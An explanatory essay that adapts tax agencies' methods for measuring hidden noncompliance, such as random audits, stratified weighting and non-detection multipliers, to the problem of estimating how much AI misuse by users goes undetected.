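# Measuring hidden AI misuse with the methods tax agencies use to measure hidden noncompliance

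## What is being estimated, and why counting caught cases does not do it

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people and businesses legally owe and the tax they pay. Many governments estimate it, even though most of the missing money was never reported to them. Their best-regarded tool is the random audit. The agency picks taxpayers at random, checks their returns closely and scales the results up to the whole population. Statisticians then correct for what the auditors missed. Economists have also run experiments on how people behave after learning they may be audited.

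Companies that offer AI models as a service have a similar problem. Some users use the models for fraud, hacking or other forbidden purposes, and the companies catch some of them. Nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows how many go uncaught. The tax methods are a natural starting point for estimating that number, though it is less clear that they would work for AI misuse, because a user who knows about the monitoring can disguise a request or take it elsewhere, much as a taxpayer can switch to cash.

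### The parts of the tax gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses two versions of the tax gap. The gross tax gap is the tax that taxpayers owe but do not pay voluntarily and on time, which the IRS (2024) projected at $696 billion for tax year 2022. The IRS expects to collect about $90 billion of that eventually through late payments and enforcement, leaving a net tax gap of $606 billion. About 85% of the tax owed is paid voluntarily and on time.

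The IRS also splits the gross gap by type of noncompliance. Nonfiling, at $63 billion, is tax not paid on time by people who did not file a return on time. Underreporting, by far the largest part at $539 billion, is tax that people understated on returns they filed on time. Underpayment, at $94 billion, is tax that people reported on time but did not pay on time.

Some of these parts are harder to measure than others. The agency can measure underpayment largely from its own records, since the taxpayer has already reported the debt. With underreporting, the agency has a return, but the figure on it is false. With nonfiling, there may be no return, and the OECD's *Tax gap estimation* (2024), which draws on a survey of national tax agencies, notes that the agency may not know who the people involved are. AI misuse resembles underreporting when the company has a record of the use that looks innocent,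 and nonfiling when it has no record.

The American estimates for 2022 are projections from the compliance behaviour the IRS found in audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The agency reports that voluntary compliance held steady at 85%, but that steadiness is largely an assumption. No newer figure has replaced this estimate. Barry Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS still lists its autumn 2025 update as delayed.

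### Two unknowns

*Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020), by the British tax agency HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), makes a distinction that is useful well beyond tax. An agency that estimates noncompliance from audits has to work out what it missed in the cases it did not audit, and also what it missed in the cases it did. Choosing cases at random solves the first problem, at least for taxpayers on the agency's books, but not the second. If auditors overlook half of all hidden income, even a perfectly random sample will give an estimate half the true size. HMRC calls this uncorrected figure the "detectable gap", meaning what the agency would find if it audited everybody with the same limitations.

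The second unknown can be nearly as large as everything the examiners found. In the American estimate for 2014 to 2016, correcting for overlooked income raised individuals' estimated underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS therefore estimates that its examiners, working on a random sample, found only about 52 cents of each underreported dollar. GAO also criticised the IRS for not having studied why its examiners miss so much.

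An AI provider is a company that runs a model as a service, and misuse is any use that breaks the provider's stated rules or the law. Providers keep logs of what users typed and what the model returned or did. No staff could read all of this traffic, so providers run classifiers on it, which are programs that automatically label text or behaviour as a likely violation. People then review some of what the classifiers flag.

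The first unknown is the misuse in accounts that no person or thorough automated check examined. The second is the misuse in accounts that somebody examined and passed as clean. The reasons HMRC gives for audits missing noncompliance have fairly direct counterparts here. Inexperienced auditors find less, and presumably so do inexperienced reviewers. Taxpayers conceal things, and users can too, by inventing a harmless purpose or splitting a job into pieces that each look innocent. Auditors also do badly when they have no outside record to check a return against. Reviewers of logs are nearly always in that position, because the logs don't show what a user does with the text after copying it.

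Outsiders cannot quantify this second unknown for the leading companies. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested safeguards that anyone can buy or download, but could not include the companies' own monitoring systems because they were not accessible. The paper adds that no public evaluation of those systems existed.

### Which rule, and which unit

An estimate of misuse has to specify which rule counts as broken, and the choice greatly affects the result. The gross tax gap includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion, and about 15% of federal tax goes unpaid by that measure. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates fraud alone, meaning wilful misrepresentation, at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or roughly 2% to 6% of all federal tax owed. The comparison is loose because GAO also drew on estimates of evasion in the shadow economy. In Britain, HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25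 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) attributes 12% of the gap to evasion, 16% to error and 35% to a failure to take reasonable care.

Providers' rules also differ greatly in importance. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, publishes a single count of accounts banned for breaching its usage policy, its terms of service or its list of supported regions. Somebody who drafts a cover letter from an unsupported country and somebody who builds ransomware have both broken a rule. A rate that pools these violations could double because the list of countries changed, even if dangerous misuse stayed the same.

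Other rules depend on the user's intent, which is even harder to judge. A thief and a company training its staff may ask for a convincing phishing email in identical words. The IRS has the same problem. GAO found that the IRS lacks the data to separate wilful underreporting from mistakes.

An estimate also depends on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows the difference, although its figures concern users in distress and not misuse. It estimates that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For signs of heavy emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user figures are higher because one such message is enough to count a user, while most of that user's other messages are ordinary.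 The period matters for the same reason. Over a year, more users would have at least one such message than in any single week, while the share of messages might stay the same.

Accounts are a convenient unit for a provider because it bans accounts. But the number of accounts can differ from the number of people using them, since one scammer can open a hundred accounts and a hundred employees can share one. Counting conversations avoids that problem, but a user can spread one project over many conversations, none of which appears to break a rule by itself.

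Most people care about harm. Tax agencies have an advantage in measuring it because they count money, so one large evasion automatically outweighs thousands of small slips. AI misuse has no such common unit, and the damage happens where the provider cannot see it.

Revenue is one possible stand-in. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its filing to go public that rule-breaking customers had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That figure weights customers by their spending, which may have little to do with the harm they cause. It also covers only the customers Anthropic had identified, not those it missed (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026).

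### Why caught cases cannot stand in for the total

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts for running scams in one half-year and 2,000 in the next. There may have been 10,000 scam accounts in both periods, with the provider catching 10% of them at first and then 20%. Or the provider may have caught 10% both times while the number of scam accounts doubled. The number could even have halved, to 5,000, if the provider caught 40% in the second period. The number of bans equals the number of scam accounts multiplied by the share caught, so it can't show on its own how much each changed. The share caught depends on how many accounts the provider checks and how well, so a bigger safety team can increase bans even when misuse hasn't risen.

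Real counts are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's bans rose from a reported 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. This nearly eightfold increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, stricter enforcement of one particular rule, or a few operators opening accounts in bulk, and the totals alone do not favour any of these explanations.

British tax figures include both the amount caught and an estimate of the amount missed. In 2024-25 HMRC secured a record £48 billion through its compliance work, money that it says would otherwise have gone unpaid. It estimated the tax gap for the same year at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of tax due, up from 6.0% the year before. The rise is weak evidence that the gap grew, because HMRC revises these estimates heavily. Over two years, it raised its figure for 2022-23 from 4.8% to 6.6%. Still, the estimates give no support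 for the idea that the gap was closing, which a reader might well have concluded from the record £48 billion alone.

A provider also can't estimate the overall violation rate by applying the rate among the accounts it investigates to everyone. It investigates accounts that its classifiers flag, just as tax agencies choose most of their audits because something looks wrong. Suppose it investigates 1,000 suspicious accounts out of a million and finds that 400 are breaking the rules. Applying that 40% to the whole service would give 400,000 violators, which is implausibly high. Assuming that the other 999,000 accounts are all innocent gives a rate of 0.04%, which is only a minimum. The investigations provide almost no information about where the true rate falls between those two figures, because the provider picked the accounts for being unlike the rest.

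Tax agencies accept this point about their own targeted audits. According to the OECD, Canada audits large corporations based on risk and does not extrapolate directly from the results. Instead, it runs two statistical models, one that can underestimate the tax gap and one that can overestimate it, and treats their results as lower and upper bounds. Such models can narrow the range, but only by making assumptions about the companies that nobody audited.

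Published case studies are even more selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. These cases are good evidence of what some people attempt, but they don't show how many people attempt it.

### Rate, detection and coverage

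Three quantities are enough to state the problem exactly. The true misuse rate, *r*, is the rate among accounts in the sampling frame, which is the list of accounts the provider can sample from. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that an examiner who looks at a violating account recognises the violation. Coverage, *c*, is the share of all users who are in the sampling frame.

Now suppose a provider draws 10,000 accounts at random, examines each one, and finds 30 violators. The observed rate is 0.3%. If *d* is 0.6, the examiners found only six in ten of the violators in front of them, so the sample really held 30 / 0.6 = 50:

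*r* = (30 / 10,000) / 0.6 = 0.5%

The estimated rate is quite sensitive to *d*. With a detection probability of 0.3, the same 30 violators would imply a rate of 1%, and with 0.9, they would imply about 0.33%. Tax agencies have several ways of estimating *d*, but none is fully satisfactory.

The calculation assumes that all 30 really did break the rule, which is a strong assumption when violations are rare. If the examiners wrongly flagged one innocent account in a thousand, they would add about ten false violators to the 30 real ones. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000.

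Coverage comes last, and in this example it does the most damage. Suppose that the frame takes in 80% of users, and write *u* for the misuse rate among the other 20%:

population rate = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *u* = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × *u*

The population rate is 0.4% if nobody outside the frame misuses the service and 20.4% if everybody outside it does. With no information about the missing fifth, any rate in between is consistent with the sample. Sampling error adds much less uncertainty, since a count of 30 is compatible with an *r* of roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. The upper extreme is implausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the sample. If such evidence showed that misuse is at most ten times as common outside the frame as inside, the upper limit would fall to 1.4%.

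Research on AI use usually has incomplete coverage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of how well researchers can forecast a new model's misbehaviour, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It left out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. Neither omission matters much for forecasting misbehaviour, but the first would be worrying in an estimate of misuse, because a careful wrongdoer has an obvious reason to switch data sharing off.

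That wrongdoer also illustrates why *r*, *d* and *c* are not fixed properties of a service. Each can change once users know that somebody is watching. Suppose the provider in the example announces its audits, repeats the exercise a few months later, and this time finds 15 violators instead of 30. At least three quite different things could have happened:

| What violators did after the announcement | *r* | *d* | Found in 10,000 | Misuse in the whole population |
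|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first audit) | 0.5% | 0.6 | 30 | – |
| Half of them stopped | 0.25% | 0.6 | 15 | Lower |
| All carried on, better disguised | 0.5% | 0.3 | 15 | Unchanged |
| Half moved to a service outside the frame | 0.25% | 0.6 | 15 | Unchanged |

The move to another service would be especially easy to miss. Violators are so few that their departure would lower coverage only from 80% to about 79.8% of users, but half of the misuse that the provider could once have sampled would be out of its sight.

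## How random audit programmes draw and weight a sample

Tax agencies seldom give every taxpayer the same chance of selection, as an AI provider does when it draws 10,000 accounts at random. A few taxpayers have far more money to hide than the rest, and a simple random sample would include hardly any of them. Agencies therefore divide taxpayers into groups, sample some groups much more heavily than others, and weight the results to correct for the imbalance. The IRS's National Research Program (NRP) works this way, and its audits are the main evidence for US estimates of underreporting by individuals.

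### One return's path through the American programme

Suppose a married couple files a joint return. She earns a salary, he runs a one-man roofing business, and they have interest from a savings account. Under the NRP's traditional method, the IRS first sorts individual returns into strata, groups that it samples at different rates. According to GAO, the characteristics that define the strata include reported income, self-employment and claims for refundable tax credits. The IRS then draws returns at random within each stratum, and the couple's return is among those selected.

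The IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) describes the next stage, called classification. Staff compare the return with what third parties have reported, such as wages from the employer and interest from the bank, and look for items that seem large, unusual or questionable. The wife's salary and the interest match, so the examiner can probably leave them alone. Most of the roofing income can't be checked this way, because homeowners don't report what they pay a roofer. The IRS routinely makes this kind of business income a mandatory issue, which the examiner has to look into.

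Staff also choose the type of audit at this stage. If a return raises only a few simple questions, the IRS handles them by post, phone and fax. A more complicated return, like the roofer's, goes to an examiner who meets the taxpayer, either at an IRS office or in a field audit that may include a visit to the business. If everything on a simple return matches the third-party records and nothing seems to be missing, the IRS doesn't contact the taxpayer. That return stays in the sample and in effect counts as correct. The term "random audit" is therefore slightly misleading, because the IRS selects returns at random but decides how thoroughly to check each one based on how it looks.

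The examiner has to cover every mandatory issue and may add others if something looks suspicious. This usually makes an NRP audit broader than a targeted one, although the IRS says that targeted audits of complex returns sometimes go deeper and may detect more. Suppose the examiner finds cash jobs the roofer left out and concludes that the couple owe another $5,000. In its estimates, the IRS treats such adjustments as correct. It corrects only for errors in the other direction, by adding an estimate of the income that examiners missed. Taxpayers can dispute a wrong adjustment, so the assumption is easier to accept here than it would be for a review of AI logs that the user never hears about.

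The last step is to weight each return by the number of returns it represents. If the couple's stratum contains three million returns and the IRS sampled 1,000 of them, their return represents 3,000 and adds $15 million to the estimated national total. The process is slow, so data for a tax year generally become available about three years after people file.

### Weights and sampling error

For each stratum *h*, let *N*ₕ be the number of returns in the population and *n*ₕ the number that the agency audits. Let *m*ₕ be the average understated tax in the audited returns, and *s*ₕ the standard deviation, which measures how much that amount varies from one return to the next. Then:

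estimated total = sum over all strata of *N*ₕ × *m*ₕ

variance of the estimate = sum over all strata of *N*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ / *N*ₕ) × *s*ₕ² / *n*ₕ

Multiplying the stratum average by *N*ₕ is the same as multiplying each audited return's value by a weight of *N*ₕ / *n*ₕ and adding up the results. The term in brackets shrinks the variance noticeably only when the agency audits a large share of a stratum. The square root of the variance is the standard error. If the sample is reasonably large, a range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate will contain the true total 95% of the time.

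Suppose a country has one million returns and its agency can afford 1,000 audits:

| | Ordinary returns | High-income returns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of returns | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Average understated tax | $500 | $20,000 |
| Standard deviation | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Total understated tax | $495 million | $200 million |
| Audits in proportion to numbers | 990 | 10 |
| Audits with oversampling | 660 | 340 |

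If the agency spreads its audits in proportion to the number of returns in each group, only ten fall on the high-income returns, which vary enormously. The standard error of the total is then about $322 million. If the true total is $695 million, the 95% range runs from roughly $60 million to $1.3 billion, which is too wide to be of much use. If the agency does the same number of audits overall but assigns 340 of them to high-income returns, the standard error falls to about $94 million and the range narrows to between $510 million and $880 million.

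The 660 and 340 come from a standard rule that allocates audits in proportion to *N*ₕ × *s*ₕ, the size of the stratum times its variability. High-income returns make up 1% of the population here and get 34% of the audits. Each audited high-income return therefore has a weight of about 29, against 1,500 for an ordinary return. An analyst who forgot the weights and scaled up the sample average would get $7.1 billion, about ten times the true figure.

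The American figures show a milder version of the same imbalance. The IRS estimates that taxpayers with true incomes of $200,000 or more account for 31% of individuals' underreporting, while only about 6% of families have incomes that high. But if a handful of people who each report $5 million or more are hiding huge sums, even fairly heavy oversampling may miss all of them. The estimate is then too low. It also looks more precise than it is, because the agency calculates the standard deviation *s*ₕ from the same sample, and *s*ₕ is small when the extreme cases are missing.

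Readers can't check any of this from the published totals for the US tax gap. According to GAO, the IRS gives no standard errors for its estimates because it builds them from several methods whose errors are hard to combine.

### Shrinking samples

The NRP replaced the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which examiners went through sampled returns line by line. The IRS last ran that programme for tax year 1988, and 13 years of returns went by before the first NRP study. The samples have since become much smaller, as GAO's figures show:

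| Tax year | Approximate returns per year | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First NRP study |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 | Yearly samples, pooled over three years |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments of tax credits |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | Smaller general sample |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half traditional, half chosen with machine learning |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Machine learning only |
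| 2021 | 4,000 | Machine learning only |

The move to yearly samples in 2006 reduced precision only slightly, since three yearly samples of about 13,000 returns each contain nearly as many returns as the single study for 2001. It also gave the IRS newer data each year. The cuts from 2016 onwards, which the IRS attributes to declining resources, reduced precision much more. Other things being equal, going from 14,000 returns to 4,000 nearly doubles the standard error. The loss can be worse for small groups. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500.

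### Choosing the sample with machine learning

The IRS hopes to make these smaller samples more useful by predicting which returns are worth auditing. It still sorts returns by the broad characteristics on the form. Machine-learning models then score each return on its risk of noncompliance and on how much the tax bill might change after an audit. The IRS draws one sample at random from the scored returns and another for yield.

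To draw the random sample of 1,500 returns, the IRS groups returns by how much it might learn from them about kinds of noncompliance that are new or that it hasn't seen in recent audits, then selects at random within each group. Every return has some chance of selection. For the yield sample, the IRS ranks the remaining returns by the likelihood of a large tax change and picks 2,500 from the upper end. It skipped this sample in 2020 because of a pandemic backlog.

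Using predictions to form the subgroups doesn't bias the estimate, though poor predictions make it less precise. Returns can have unequal chances of selection as long as the agency knows those chances and none is zero, because it can weight each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection. A return with a 1 in 2,000 chance, for example, represents 2,000 returns. The IMF guide *Corporate Income Tax Gap Estimation by Using Bottom-Up Techniques in Selected Countries* (Barra, Hutton and Prokof'yeva, 2023) describes a random audit programme as one that gives each taxpayer an equal probability of selection, which is stricter than necessary.

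When an agency selects returns for yield, those with low scores have no chance of entering the sample, so no weight can make the sample represent them. The agency can still validly use the 2,500 yield audits by treating them as a separate stratum with a weight of one, but the 1,500 random audits then have to represent all other returns. The United States has roughly 150 million individual returns, so a randomly audited return represents about 100,000 returns on average. One with $20,000 of understated tax would add $2 billion to the national estimate.

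The agency gets more audits that find noncompliance, collects more tax, and learns more about high-income noncompliance. IRS officials told GAO that they expected these benefits in some areas. They also said that the smaller samples would make the overall tax gap estimate more uncertain, and that they might have to supplement them with results from targeted audits. A less obvious drawback is that models trained on past audits can learn only from evasion that past examiners found. The subgroups for new kinds of noncompliance are a sensible precaution against this, though it is hard to say how well they work.

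GAO's 2024 report was mostly critical of how the IRS had managed the change. The IRS had not documented which modelling options it had chosen or how it had set the risk levels that sort returns into groups. Several key documents were drafts, and no analyst could have rerun the selection from them. The weights depend on each return's chance of selection, so an agency can't check them without being able to reconstruct the selection. The IRS had also stopped using the traditional method after 2019 without a plan for judging whether the new one was better.

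The IRS had completed most of the documentation by August 2025, according to GAO's follow-up, but its work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities. Its plan for evaluating the redesign, which is still incomplete, includes the number of audits that end with no change to the tax owed and the size of the changes in the others. These are good measures of yield but poor measures of whether the sample gives an accurate estimate of the tax gap, since an accurate sample of a mostly compliant population should contain many audits that find nothing.

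### Britain's 330 companies

HMRC calls its random audits the random enquiry programme. Its rules are stricter than the American ones in one respect. Under the *Enquiry Manual*, HMRC's staff guidance on people's income tax returns, staff must never reject a random case because it looks low-risk. They must work it like any other full enquiry, examining the records behind the return, and must not let the taxpayer know that the selection was random.

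The weakness is the small sample. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle (2026) notes in *How Andy Burnham could raise £15bn* that HMRC randomly audits only about 330 of roughly two million small companies each year. (Small here generally means a turnover below £10 million and fewer than 20 employees.) Each audited company therefore represents about 6,000 on average, so one found to owe an extra £50,000 would add about £300 million to the national estimate.

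HMRC estimates from these audits that small companies failed to pay £17.3 billion of corporation tax in 2024-25, or 44.6% of what they owed (*Tax gaps*, 2026, corporation tax chapter). The 95% confidence interval, which Neidle takes from HMRC's tables, runs from £10.9 billion to £28.3 billion. HMRC defines the tax due as what it expects to receive plus the gap, so a larger gap also means more tax due. As a share of the tax due, the interval is therefore about 34% to 57%. Neidle puts it at 28% to 72%, apparently by holding the tax due fixed at its central estimate. Even the narrower range is very wide for a figure that makes up nearly a third of the British tax gap.

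The same audits found that 55% of small companies understated their tax in 2022-23, up from 20% in 2018-19, though part of the rise reflects a change in how HMRC carried out and recorded checks from 2019-20. With 330 audits, the sampling error on that 55% is only about five percentage points either way. A modest random sample can estimate the share of companies that break the rules fairly accurately but still leave the amount of money uncertain by a factor of two or more, because a few large cases account for so much of it. A random audit of AI use would probably have the same difficulty, and would estimate the share of accounts that break a rule more accurately than the harm they do.

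HMRC uses moving averages to reduce the fluctuations that small samples cause in its figures. Neidle reports that it smooths the small-company series over several years, and that in a related series for business partnerships it averages three years, giving double weight to the current one. If audits put the gap at 40% in the current year and at 30% and 50% in the other two years, the published figure would be (30 + 50 + 2 × 40) / 4 = 40%. If each year's audits are equally precise, this cuts the standard error by about 39%. But it also spreads a sudden real change over three years of published figures and makes neighbouring years look more alike than they were. The summary chapter of HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) adds that HMRC has recently extended rolling averages to small businesses' income tax and payroll taxes, after cutting the samples for those too.

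The figures for the two latest years contain no random audits, because enquiries take a long time to finish and the most recent sample of small companies covers 2022-23. For later years HMRC holds the percentage gap before enforcement constant and applies it to the growing tax base. The estimated gap rose from £15.0 billion in 2022-23 to £17.3 billion in 2024-25, but that increase reflects growth in the tax base and can't show whether companies became less honest. The confidence interval covers only sampling error and not the error this projection may add, so the real uncertainty is larger.

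These projections have tended to be too low. HMRC first put the overall tax gap for 2023-24 at 5.3%, or £46.8 billion, and a year later raised it to 6.0%, or £52.8 billion, according to KPMG. HMRC attributes its revisions mainly to newly completed random enquiries, newer data on consumer spending and changes in method. The previous edition had also raised the figure for the year before, according to Tax Adviser's *The Tax Gap*. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) observes that the revisions almost always go up. If projection errors were random, about half the revisions should go down. One likely reason for the pattern is that holding the percentage constant misses any rise already under way. HMRC now rates the uncertainty of the small-company estimate as "high", up from "medium" a year earlier.

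### Australia, Canada and Denmark

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) also runs a random enquiry programme. For small businesses, the ATO extrapolates to the population from the share of sampled taxpayers whose returns needed amending and the average size of the amendments (*Methodology*, 2024). If 40% of 100,000 companies needed an amendment averaging $5,000, for example, the unreported total would be $200 million. The ATO makes separate calculations for companies and for individuals in business, and pools up to three years of audits for each estimate. Separating the share from the average amendment is useful because more taxpayers might make mistakes while the typical mistake gets smaller.

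In Australia, staff verify the returns of sampled people they consider low-risk and audit only the others, according to the ATO's *Individuals not in business tax gap technical guide 2022* (2022). This is closer to the American practice than to the British rule of working every case in full. It takes less work, but any taxpayer considered low-risk who has well-hidden income will count as compliant.

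Britain's sample looks especially small next to other countries' samples. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) quotes the Centre for the Study of Taxation, a British research centre, which analysed the IMF's review of small-company estimates. Canada used 4,500 audits, and Denmark used 350 for a business population a tenth the size of Britain's. Britain audits about 17 in every 100,000 businesses, compared with around 100 in the other countries.

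However, the rate per 100,000 is a misleading way to rank these programmes, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of audits and hardly at all on the share of the population they cover, as the variance formula shows. Denmark's 350 audits should give about the same relative precision as Britain's 330, if companies in the two countries vary to a similar degree, even though Denmark's sampling rate is far higher. Canada's sample should have a standard error less than a third as large. An AI provider with hundreds of millions of users would therefore not need a bigger sample than a small competitor to estimate its overall misuse rate equally well.

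### What the method depends on

A random sample can only include taxpayers on the agency's list, so the estimate can depend heavily on who is left out. Sweden's tax agency used random audits to estimate the corporate tax gap at 1.3% of tax due for 2016 to 2023. Pedersen and Christiansen (2025), in *Corporate Income Tax Gap Estimation Based on Operational Audits*, instead used 6,040 targeted audits, corrected statistically for how the agency had selected them, and estimated 2.2%. They suggest that the difference comes from some 166,000 businesses with turnover below 100,000 kronor (roughly $10,000), which the random programme left out and assumed were as compliant as larger ones. These businesses account for about 90% of the gap in the corrected estimate.

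That explanation is only partly convincing. If the smallest businesses account for 90% of a 2.2% gap, the other businesses account for only about 0.2% of tax due, far less than the 1.3% that the random audits found, so the two methods seem to disagree about larger businesses too. Still, the Swedish agency had no audit evidence for its assumption about the businesses it left out, and more random audits of the same population would not have provided any.

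Britain has a version of the same problem with companies that trade while claiming to be dormant. Neidle notes that random audits won't detect them, and HMRC has to estimate the lost tax separately and with great uncertainty. An AI provider has a good list of its own accounts but no list of people who use someone else's model.

Audits also need the power to obtain records. British tax staff can examine the books behind a return, and American auditors can compare a return with the payments that employers and banks have to report. An AI provider may already hold a full log of the conversation, while a tax agency starts with only the taxpayer's summary. But the provider has no equivalent of the bank's report and cannot make users hand over records of what they did next.

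Finally, the violation has to be common enough to appear in the sample. At a rate of 55%, a sample of 330 companies yields about 180 cases, which is plenty for estimating how common understatement is. If only one company in 1,000 were breaking the rule, the same sample would probably contain no violators.

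## Correcting for what auditors fail to find

More random audits would narrow the confidence interval around Britain's small-company estimate, but they wouldn't account for the income that auditors overlook. To correct for this, tax agencies multiply what their auditors find by a non-detection multiplier. If auditors find a share *d* of all understated tax, the multiplier is 1 / *d*, so it is 2 if they find half. Estimating *d* is hard because the missed income doesn't appear in the audit results.

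HMRC compared five approaches in 2020. It had been using American multipliers, which the International Monetary Fund had advised it in 2013 to replace with British ones. One approach was to publish the audit results without a multiplier. This needs no further data or assumptions and gives the detectable gap, a lower bound on the real one. HMRC rejected this option because it wanted to estimate all the missing tax and not publish a figure it knew was too low.

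### Checking auditors against records they had not seen

The American multipliers came from matching audit results to third-party records. In a 1976 compliance study, IRS auditors worked without the documents that third parties such as employers and banks had filed about each taxpayer. The IRS then compared those documents with what the auditors had found. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), for every $1.00 of documented income that the auditors caught a taxpayer hiding, they missed another $2.28. They had found about 30% of the hidden documented income, which gives a multiplier of 3.28.

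This is the only one of the five approaches that checks auditors against outside evidence. But the IRS measured only how well auditors found income that had left a paper trail, which cash often doesn't, and then applied the multiplier to income that auditors had found without documents. HMRC acknowledges that matching doesn't show how much auditors miss when there is nothing to match.

HMRC adopted the American multipliers in 2005. They varied by type of error, such as hidden income or overstated expenses, and the American types did not quite fit the errors in British audits. HMRC therefore sorted its own errors into broad categories and gave each one the closest American multiplier. If half the understated tax came from hidden income with a multiplier of 3, for example, and half from overstated expenses with a multiplier of 1, the combined multiplier would be 2. The values in HMRC's 2020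 paper were as follows (self assessment is the system in which people file their own income tax returns):

| Random audits of | Central multiplier | Implied share found | Lower and upper multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self assessment, business | 1.908 | 52% | 1.000 to 3.075 |
| Self assessment, non-business | 1.260 | 79% | 1.000 to 1.928 |
| Small companies' corporation tax | 1.376 | 73% | 1.000 to 1.859 |

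The lower multiplier of 1.000 is correct only if auditors found everything. For business self assessment, if the audit-based estimate is £1 billion, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from £1 billion to £3.1 billion, before allowing for sampling error.

HMRC could not repeat the American study, because its auditors have third-party records from the start. It could perhaps have withheld the records from some of them, but that would have measured how well auditors work without information they normally have. The old multipliers have the same defect, because much of what the 1976 auditors missed would be in a modern auditor's file.

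### Asking experts

HMRC also considered passing audits to a second group of highly experienced auditors, who would look for items the first auditor had not fully examined and estimate the tax still missing. If a case was still open, they could make further checks instead of estimating.

HMRC turned this down mainly because of the resources it would have taken. Ten of its tax gap models relied on audit data, and each would have needed its own reviews. Experts would have had to leave high-risk cases to do the reviews, audits would have taken longer, and the experts would still have missed some noncompliance. A second review should take an AI provider much less work, because two people can read the same log without involving the user.

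HMRC chose the Delphi technique, a structured way of collecting expert judgement. It divided auditors from different parts of the country into small groups, keeping junior and very senior staff apart. The groups discussed why audits in their area miss tax, for instance because a taxpayer won't cooperate. Each auditor then filled in an anonymous questionnaire estimating the losses from each cause. HMRC twice sent back the average answers and asked for new estimates, then used the average from the third round as the multiplier.

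The technique is cheap, it reflects British conditions, and HMRC can repeat it if its audits change substantially. HMRC concedes that nobody could replicate the result and that a different panel might give a different answer. A more basic problem is that the auditors were estimating amounts that neither they nor their colleagues had seen. Showing people the group average also tends to pull their answers together, so agreement in the third round is weak evidence that the answer is right. If every auditor on the panel underrates some new way of hiding income, they will probably agree on a multiplier that is too low.

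In the 2020 edition of its estimates, HMRC used Delphi multipliers only for self assessment estimates that rely on targeted audits. It kept the American multipliers for random audits but planned to replace them in later editions. Neidle notes that the 2026 range for small companies still includes an adjustment for undetected noncompliance, though HMRC's corporation tax chapter does not give the multiplier. In the notes to a preliminary estimate for 2022, Australia's tax agency, the ATO, said it was also still working on non-detection estimates for its own random audits.

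### Comparing auditors with each other

The remaining approach, detection controlled estimation, needs no outside records or opinions. Jonathan Feinstein, of the Yale School of Management, developed it in the late 1980s. He modeled the amount an examiner finds as the true unreported amount multiplied by the fraction that examiner tends to detect. If two examiners have similar cases and one finds much less, the difference must come from the examiners, not the taxpayers.

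Suppose two auditors each receive 1,000 returns drawn at random from the same population. Auditor A finds violations in 120 of them, or 12%, and auditor B in 60, or 6%. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be luck, so B is presumably missing violations that A would have caught. The method uses A as the standard, which gives an estimate that 12% of all the returns contain a violation and that B finds half of them. Together the auditors found violations in 9% of the returns they examined, and the correction raises this to 12%.

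But A may miss violations too. If A finds only 60% of them, the true rate is 12% / 0.6 = 20%, and B finds only 30%. The auditors' results would look exactly the same in both cases:

| | True rate | A's detection | B's detection | A finds | B finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finds everything | 12% | 100% | 50% | 12% | 6% |
| A misses some | 20% | 60% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

No amount of data of this kind would separate these two possibilities. The method can correct for differences between auditors, but not for evasion that even the best auditor misses.

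The method can also overcorrect. Suppose 30 of the 120 taxpayers A called violators were honest. If A missed no violators, the true rate would be 9%, but the method would still estimate 12% because it treats A's mistakes as violations that B missed.

This comparison requires the examiners to have similar caseloads. If managers had given B the simpler returns, B's lower figure might be accurate. This is a concern in the American programme because the IRS chooses returns at random but assigns them to types of examiner by complexity, and the most experienced examiners may get the hardest. The IRS model adjusts for characteristics of the return and the type of examiner, but it can only adjust for differences that the IRS has recorded.

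The caseloads also have to be large enough to distinguish a difference in skill from chance. With 15 returns each, A would find about two violators and B about one, which is no evidence that A is more skilled. They would need about 180 returns each for a gap between 12% and 6% to be clear evidence.

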